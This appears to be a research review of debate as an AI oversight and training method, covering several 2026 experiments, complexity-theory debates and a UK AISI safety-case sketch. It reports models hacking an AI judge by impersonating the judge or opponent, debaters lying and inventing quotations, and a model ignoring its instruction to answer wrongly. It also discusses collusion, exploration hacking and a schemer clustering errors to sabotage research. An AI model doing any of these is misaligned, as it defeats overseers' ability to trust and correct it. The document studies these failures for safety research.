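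### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost all problems. If Bob won every debate, correct and wrong answers would earn Alice the same reward, and she would have nothing to learn from. The team got its main results only after limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words.

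The experiment tested whether debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in whatever assigns its reward. The "RLAIF" in the paper's title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, meaning that an AI judge assigns the reward. The debaters' model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed. It could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the debaters' model could at the start, but that model soon overtook it.

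Without an opponent, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while her reward kept rising. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob in the game, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and direct reward. The judge's verdicts also kept tracking the truth for much longer than they did in the baseline.

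The difference between the peaks is small, and Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the stability. On a task without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so does not know when to stop. The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and gives debate a 99.87% probability of having the higher peak. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. Debate was also slower, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions.

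The baseline goes wrong so quickly partly because Alice's ability to persuade the judge transfers to new problems better than her mathematics does. Kenton and colleagues found this when they trained on a fifth of the data. They suggest that the judge's weak points may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### What Bob learned

The default instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded anything. He often convinced the judge by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped, but seldom by quibbling about the wording of the problem. A prompt that instead told him to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour.

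In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt, and care only about his effect on Alice's training. This standard is looser than the one in the theorems, where a false verdict is always a failure.

Bob's lies are harmless to Alice's training only if correct answers still win more often than wrong ones, which in these experiments depended on the word limit. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking of the judge unless the rules restrict the players. But a word limit may also leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle error. Honest debaters had a similar difficulty with the 250-character limit in OpenAI's early debates between people.

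To check whether the debaters had stopped improving, the team also matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and did the same for Bob. Both seemed to level off before the halfway point, with no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. But this comparison can only show that training has stopped finding improvements, as in the restricted game. Longer critiques were a much better strategy for Bob, and only the word limit kept him from using them.

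Another test bears on the central 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton and colleagues fixed Alice's solutions and trained only Bob, this time with the answer key. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. He could often identify the right verdict but, unlike a debater in the theorems, had trouble getting the judge to reach it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

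More debate helped when the judge was weaker. The team switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to under 50 words, so that the judge could hardly solve the problems itself. Adding a rebuttal by Alice then brought accuracy almost back to the level of two-turn debate with the normal judge. But the arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and she responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

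The team also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), but training her to win soon made her ignore the instruction. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model that had learned bad aims in training might behave differently. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two such models could collude to fool the judge. The theorems rule this out by assuming that each side plays to win.

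These results support debate as a training method on mathematics with short, checkable answers. They do not show that the debaters played close to optimally, and the judge was far from error-free. The judge also had to rule on Alice's final answer, not on her reasoning. After finding a flawed step, it might still have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer was right, which is work that debate spares the judge in the theorems.

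### Whether Bob needs to improve

The PSPACE theorem assumes that Bob plays optimally, but in practice an ordinary critic might be enough. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using critics not trained alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic, and concluded that training Bob with her was essential. Arcadia Alignment's July 2026 experiment suggests that this joint training may not be essential.

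Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection instead of training its debaters, generating many candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as the judge and scored every line of play. Bob's best critique of a solution is the one that lowers its score most, and Alice's best solution is the one that scores highest against Bob's best critique of it. This is backward induction on a small sample of the possible moves, so it approximates optimal play directly.

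The experiment covered 28 questions from programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When Alice chose her best solution against the judge alone, her win rate on the programming questions rose while her accuracy fell. Adding an ordinary critique by Bob removed this effect. Replacing that critique with the best of ten critiques by Bob made almost no difference in any of the three fields. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

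On one programming question, a stronger critique defeated a wrong answer even though the critique also contained an error. The program had to compute the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. Alice had guessed a formula from a single worked example. In a weak critique, Bob tried a few small cases and wrongly found that they all fitted her formula, which left her with a 59% chance of winning. In a stronger one, he tried a tree with a centre and two end points, where her formula gives 6, and said that the true value was 4. The judge accepted this refutation, and Alice's chance of winning fell to zero. The true value is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average.

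On other questions, even the best of ten critiques contained no counterexample. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the averages across questions are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from optimising Bob. The experimenters ran the debaters without hidden reasoning to save money. As a result, Bob sometimes listed several flaws and took them back before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. A follow-up analysis found that most of the gain from extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them. Choosing the strongest critique helped noticeably only on programming questions with rebuttals.

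The two findings may be compatible. Over thousands of training examples, Alice can learn tricks that repeatedly work on one fixed critic, whereas picking the best of 20 solutions to a single question gives her little chance to learn them. Arcadia Alignment names this as a main limitation of its method. Adding Bob helped in most cases, so the null result does not count against debate. But the result weakens the case for self-play, because an opponent far from optimal did nearly as well as a better one.

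### When a weak judge can use a critic

Training also depends on whether the judge can learn anything from Bob. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied this with untrained debaters in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles. They added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post they rewrote in June. Bob could agree with Alice if he thought she was right. In the baseline, Alice defended her solution unopposed.

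| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in verdict accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
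| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only above a threshold of capability. Bob must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what he says. When gpt-oss-20B judged the code problems after hearing only from Alice, it did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. When Bob also took part, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

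The judges here fell well short of the threshold that Irving and colleagues had suggested, above which only the debaters' capacity matters. Qwen3.5-35B judged 88% of cases correctly when Bob was right about a program, but only 47% when he was wrong. Some of this gap arises because Bob tends to be wrong on harder problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges adopting the view of a better-informed critic, which helps only as long as Bob has no reason to mislead them.

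Whether debate appears to help also depends on the baseline. For gpt-oss on mathematics, on a score that gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers, debate reached 0.746, compared with 0.682 for Alice's one-sided defence and 0.750 for showing the judge the bare solution with no defence. In that case Bob only undid the harm that Alice's advocacy had caused. In the other cases where debate helped, it also beat the bare solution. Bob's opening critique alone did about as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

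A judge's accuracy before a debate is not enough to predict whether the debate will help it. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and tried several language models as judges. Before the debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged about 85% of the claims correctly. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 judged 90.4% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 judged 78.9% correctly, though Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance.

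In the comments on the June post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was a grading procedure with an assistant, not adversarial debate. The team conceded that the game was not adversarial and plans to train debaters on both this version and a zero-sum one. The study therefore suggests that critics can help with grading on tasks where the answer is easy to check. It does not test optimal play, because neither debater was rewarded for winning.

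### Training the prover and the estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained debaters on prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob states how likely each is to be true. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Both debaters started as Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and two later runs used versions with three and eight billion. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the debates in place of a human.

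Guan and Hou followed the theory's advice to update Bob more often than Alice, giving him five updates for each of hers. They also gave Bob more help than he has in the theorem by training him to match the stronger model's ratings of all the subclaims. In the theorem, a human judgement settles only the last subclaim.

Even so, he learned little. His accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and in a sample debate after training he rated nearly every subclaim close to 50%. Alice's average reward stayed near zero or below it, and her behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Her subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

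Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but their evidence is inconclusive because all their models were small, the debates were shallow, and the largest run covered only 120 training steps in four days. They also report that the debaters settled into strategies that exploit Bob's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that Alice barely changed. If Alice had learned to win by deception, that would be evidence of bad incentives, but learning almost nothing shows only that the reward had little effect on Alice's training.

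The debaters also did not meet the theorem's conditions of stable arguments and near-optimal play. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, and they say their results do not refute the protocol. The experiment is evidence against the hope that small models will learn the protocol through ordinary reinforcement learning. For the next attempt, Guan and Hou propose first checking that the stand-in judge gives consistent answers, then training Bob on a curated set of coherent subclaims until his estimates are reliable, and only then training the two debaters against each other.

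## How the results have been read and what they can support

The debaters trained in 2026 had weak judges and only a few turns, which is far from the optimal play the theorems assume. Alignment researchers began arguing in July 2020 about what a theorem on optimal play shows about systems that fall short of it, in response to a blog post by Evan Hubinger that ranked proposals for training AI systems by complexity class.

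### Hubinger's ranking

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* models the human supervisor as a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that can question the AI model $M$ during training. It puts no limit on the model's computing power. A proposal "accesses" a class $C$ if, for every problem $L$ in $C$, the supervisor has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly:

$$\forall L\in C\;\;\exists H\;\;\forall M \text{ optimal for } H:\quad M(x)=\text{yes}\iff x\in L.$$

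Hubinger points out that this means only that the answers are correct at the optimum, not that the supervisor could check them.

Several of the proposals build on an idea that Barnes explained in the interview with Filan. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is the answer a person would give if they could pass sub-questions to copies of themselves, who could do the same in turn. Amplification trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. In market making, one model predicts what the person will conclude, and a second looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Some versions add pointers, which let a person work with a text of any length by looking at small parts of it. Hubinger's original list was as follows, where R is the class of all yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves, however long it takes:

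| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling (models help people evaluate other models) |
| EXP | Market making |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

The entries are lower bounds, so a proposal's place in the ranking may reflect how hard people had looked for a proof. Some entries changed within a week. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (Hubinger, 2020) showed that amplification reaches EXP even without pointers, which also raised recursive reward modelling to EXP. A commenter had sketched a proof under the first post, in which the person asks the model what a given memory cell of a machine holds at a given time. Even if the machine runs for exponentially many steps, the question is short, and its answer depends on only a few answers about earlier times.

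Hubinger hoped the ranking would show "how far into the superhuman different systems are able to go". But a high complexity class can also mean that a proposal depends heavily on the model being exactly optimal. In the proof that amplification reaches PSPACE, the model is given a snapshot of a machine's memory and outputs whether the machine will eventually accept. The person works out the next snapshot and repeats the model's answer for that one. The person sees the result directly only at the last snapshot.

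Suppose the machine accepts after a million steps, but the model answers "reject" at every snapshot. The model then disagrees with the person only at the last snapshot, so its imitation is within one part in a million of perfect, yet all of its answers are wrong. Debate is in the same row of the table, but if neither debater can gain more than one part in a million by switching strategy, at most one verdict in a million is wrong.

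The definition requires every optimal model to be correct, which is trivially true if no optimal model exists. This can be a problem with cross-examination, which may have no equilibrium when a claim is false. The NEXP entry therefore first needs a definition of "optimal", such as one based on Stackelberg equilibrium.

### What debate can settle without optimal play

Hubinger also writes that, according to Irving and colleagues, debate reaches only NP without the assumption of optimal play. A commenter looked for this claim in the 2018 paper and could not find it. The closest statement is in the abstract, which contrasts debate under optimal play with direct judging, where one system proposes an answer and the judge checks it. Direct judging "answers only NP questions". The abstract does not mention debate with suboptimal play.

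Even the NP result assumes good play. If a network contains 300 mutual friends and Alice cannot find them, she has no list to show, and the judge wrongly answers no. If nothing is known about how the debaters play, the judge can be sure of getting both yes and no answers right only on problems in P, which the judge can solve alone.

For a problem in NP, the judge can at least verify a yes answer directly. Once the judge has checked the list of friends, it doesn't matter who found it or whether anyone played well. Winning a debate about the number of primes below a trillion doesn't establish the answer in the same way. Barnes told Filan that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent "is actually playing reasonably" and has raised the relevant criticisms. The difference between NP and PSPACE in Hubinger's remark is therefore whether an answer comes with a proof or depends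 on how well the opponent plays.

### An objection in three premises

Another commenter argued that theorems of this kind cannot establish the safety of any real system:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate, amplification and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
3. The existing arguments that these proposals are safe are about how the models behave at equilibrium.

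Premises 1 and 2 imply that nobody can build a machine that behaves as the equilibrium requires. Together with premise 3, they imply that the existing arguments do not establish the safety of any machine that people could train in this way. The commenter noted that the argument assumes P does not contain PSPACE.

That assumption is widely believed but unproved, so the objection to plain debate is conditional. For cross-examination, the gap between P and NEXP is proved, but the proof is about deterministic machines and does not by itself cover randomness or quantum effects, which physical machines can use. Few complexity theorists would expect either to close the gap, so I would not base a defence of debate on this point.

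### Classes and fixed sizes

Taken literally, premise 1 is false. As one reply pointed out, an ordinary computer can solve any computable problem, given enough time and memory. The commenter meant machines that can solve such problems in practice, but complexity classes don't identify those machines. They describe how the computing resources needed grow as questions get longer, and every real debate has a fixed length.

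Deciding who wins a debate game is PSPACE-complete in general, but optimal play can be computed when the game is short enough. A debate of 40 one-bit moves has about a trillion possible endings, so a laptop that checks a billion a second can find perfect play for both sides in under 20 minutes. With 100 one-bit moves, the same search would take about 40 trillion years. The search is also impractical for debates in ordinary language, because English carries roughly one bit of information per character, and even a single 250-character argument has far too many alternatives to check.

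A problem's complexity class can also be a poor guide to whether a person can solve a particular instance. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, remarked in the discussion that he could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P.

Another commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing an algorithm for it, and gave the example of estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design. If an AI system invents a fast method for doing this, it has done something people could not do, even though the problem was always in P. Much of what makes a system superhuman may be the ability to find such methods, which a ranking by complexity class does not measure.

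Premise 1 is still a fair objection to a guarantee that covers every question of every length, but it is a much weaker objection to a claim about the questions people actually ask, because the hardest cases may be rare among them.

### What the equilibrium has to compute

Premise 2 is true of the 2018 theorem in the relevant sense, which is that for some judges, playing perfectly on every question means solving a PSPACE-complete problem. Perfect play is not equally hard for every judge, since it is trivial when the judge ignores the debaters.

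The catalogue's proofs complicate the premise because they count each question to the model as a single step for the person, however long the model takes to answer. A person who had to wait for an exponential computation would not finish in polynomial time. The commenters agreed that the proofs need to count questions this way.

Doubly-efficient debate is the clearest exception to premise 2, because its honest debater can win in polynomial time. But it covers fewer problems, and it appeared in 2023, three years after the objection.

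Premise 3 was a fair description of the arguments in 2020. Asking only for play close to equilibrium, as a way to escape the premise, is enough for a nearly reliable verdict but does not make the debaters' task easy. If polynomial-time debaters came within, say, 10% of equilibrium on every question, running the debate several times and taking the majority verdict would be a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. Hardly any complexity theorist thinks such an algorithm exists.

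A guarantee that holds only on average survives the objection, but its failures may fall on exactly the questions where people most need help.

The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who cites the PSPACE or NEXP theorem as proof that a trained system is safe, but it does not show that such a system is unsafe. Hubinger accepted the gist of the objection but did not think it was necessarily bad news for the proposals. He thought it meant that researchers had to find guarantees that hold away from equilibrium.

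### What the proofs may still be good for

Shah rejected the literal reading and took P to stand for whatever the judge can do unaided, and PSPACE for what debate adds. On this reading, premise 1 would say that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people cannot solve, which is much less plausible. The objector replied that the post seemed to mean P literally, and suggested that AI may give only a polynomial speed-up over people.

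Even a polynomial speed-up can make it impossible for people to check a machine's work by repeating it. This would happen, for example, if a person could work through a million steps and a machine could work through the cube of that number. Doubly-efficient debate addresses this situation.

Most of the proofs in the catalogue have a person and a model simulate a Turing machine step by step, and Shah did not expect any of the proposals to work like that in practice. He found the original debate proof more convincing because it relies mainly on narrowing a disagreement until the judge can settle it, which is also the reason to expect debate to reward honesty in real systems.

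The best argument for the 2018 theorem seems to be that it shows debate works when nothing else goes wrong, which was not guaranteed. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, perfect players can end up almost as far from the truth as possible, and a designer who proved such a result about a protocol would have good reason to drop it. A positive result is weaker evidence for a protocol than a negative result is against it, because the theorem assumes away every later difficulty (a fallible judge, a flaw nobody can find, a strategy that training misses).

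Shah compared the theorems to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning. He trusts a deep-learning algorithm more if a version of it provably reaches the best policy with unlimited model capacity, computing power and data, even though no real system meets those conditions. The comparison is reasonable as a statement about sanity checks, but it makes the debate theorems look slightly stronger than they are. The PSPACE theorem doesn't model training, so unlike a convergence proof, it shows what the end point would be worth but not that training would reach it.

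Another commenter described the theorem's contribution more exactly, saying that it lets you reduce "trusting the model" to "trusting that the model has reached the optimal equilibrium". This is progress only if the second kind of trust is easier to justify.

When Filan asked how anyone could know that a protocol was good enough for training powerful systems, Barnes doubted that researchers would be able to give strong assurance. She hoped for principled arguments that certain rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies. She also thought it might be possible to prove things about a protocol from the rates at which people make mistakes and debaters find flaws.

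She was interested in debate for another reason. If two equally able systems argue and people do not favour the truth even slightly, she said, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall". That is an argument for trying debate first, and it does not depend on the PSPACE result.

Complexity theory can also be used to study directly how much time and computation alignment takes. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how long capable agents need to coordinate with people and when this is computationally feasible, and gives upper and lower bounds for several agents with several objectives. The 2018 theorem does not account for how much computation the debaters need.

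### How other works cite the theorems

Six works from 2018 to 2026 show little sign that readers routinely take the theorems as proof that debate works. The objection would matter more if they did.

Most readings of the results state the main conditions. Hubinger builds optimality into the definition of "accesses". Shah's 2020 newsletter summary specifies optimal play and adds that the judge's algorithm depends on the problem, which is easy to overlook. Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their 2023 paper by objecting that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate an exponential number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* states that its debaters are unbounded and its judge runs in polynomial time.

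The shortest version of the result is in the introduction to the original paper, where Irving and colleagues write that debate can answer any PSPACE question "using only polynomial time judges". That sentence leaves out the condition of optimal play, which they discuss in the paragraph before. They add that the result corresponds to aligned agents "exponentially smarter than the judge". A reader who saw only the sentence about PSPACE could easily take the theorem for a forecast of what debate will achieve.

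Citations of the NEXP result more often omit a condition, which is that Bob must know how Alice would answer his questions. The safety-case sketch by UK AISI mentions unbounded debaters, optimal play, cross-examination and polynomial-time judges, which is more than most citations do, but neither it nor Hubinger's list mentions this condition. The condition has no standard short name and is awkward to include in a sentence about complexity classes.

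None of the six infers from the theorems that real debates are reliable. Hubinger's remark about how far systems can go into the superhuman range comes closest to treating the theorems as evidence that debate works. Shah draws a modest conclusion and explains his reasoning.

Six works is a small sample, and people who study alignment or complexity theory wrote all of them. They are the least likely to forget the conditions, so textbooks and press coverage could treat them quite differently. At least eight later posts and comments linked to Hubinger's ranking between July 2020 and June 2025.

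### The theorems inside a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of a safety case shows where a theorem about debate would fit. In its example, an AI company uses a debate-trained system for its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

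The developer has to defend four separate claims:

| Claim | What mathematics could contribute | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Debaters of a feasible size can play such an equilibrium | Training found it, and neither debater held back better strategies |
| At any such equilibrium, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of answers are wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a full examination of every argument | A full examination would reach the truth, and small errors would not overturn it |
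| The error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ in use | A bound on the losses while training continues | The company has set up continued training correctly |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | The likely number of bad actions, given assumptions about the errors | How many bad actions it would take to do serious harm |

The 2018 theorem combines the first two claims in the phrase "under optimal play", but proving the second does not support the first.

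#### Reaching the equilibrium

UK AISI's safety case sketch cites the NEXP result but does not rely on it, because no developer will have debaters with unbounded computing power. The sketch instead requires a proof that suitable debaters exist, where one debater, Bob, needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than the other, Alice. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol UK AISI had in mind, was meant to supply this proof. The protocol's main theorem later needed a correction, so even the parts of a safety case labelled "proof" need checking.

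The sketch offers what it calls weak evidence that training can find an equilibrium known to exist. If a game is small enough to write out as a table, an algorithm can find the equilibrium in which one player commits first in time proportional to the table's size. But a debate of 100 one-bit moves would need a table with $2^{100}$ entries, and neural networks do not learn from such tables anyway.

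UK AISI's main worry at this step is exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds its best strategies during training. One suggested test is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob was probably not withholding a much better reply. This test would give some evidence about strategies that further training can reach, but less about those it can't. According to the sketch, nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees here, and its focus on exploration hacking is "mostly a hunch".

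#### From the equilibrium to the truth

The claim about low error is partly mathematical and partly empirical. A theorem can show the mathematical part, which is that debate at an approximate equilibrium gives nearly the same answers as a computation too large to run. That computation would generate every argument and counterargument and consult a simulated human judge on each line of play.

No theorem about the game can show that the full examination would be right. For it to be right, people's judgements must be free of large systematic errors, and the model that simulates those judgements must not add its own. UK AISI proposes checking people's judgements through trial debates on questions with known answers, but warns that good results in mathematics may not carry over to fields where there are no known answers to check against.

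The problem of shifting meanings, as in the iceberg example, also returns because prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination. UK AISI hopes that a future protocol can combine them.

Repeating debates helps when their errors are independent. In the sketch, a separately trained checker debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10% chance of passing each debate, its chance of passing six would be one in a million. But if it passed the first debate because the judges shared a bias, it might pass the other five for the same reason.

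#### How many errors are too many

The last claim is about how much harm a given error rate could cause. UK AISI treats every error as if a competent schemer had chosen it, and asks how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research.

Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors are independent, a run contains about ten bad actions on average, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million. But prover-estimator debate guarantees only a bound on the average error, which does not imply independence. A third of the runs could each contain 30 bad actions while the rest contained none, and the average would still be 1%. A schemer would have a strong incentive to concentrate its errors this way, so ruling out sabotage also requires a limit on how errors cluster.

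UK AISI restricts the sketch to settings where a few mistakes do little damage. If a single bad action were enough to cause a disaster, the same 1% error rate would make a disaster almost certain within 1,000 independent actions.
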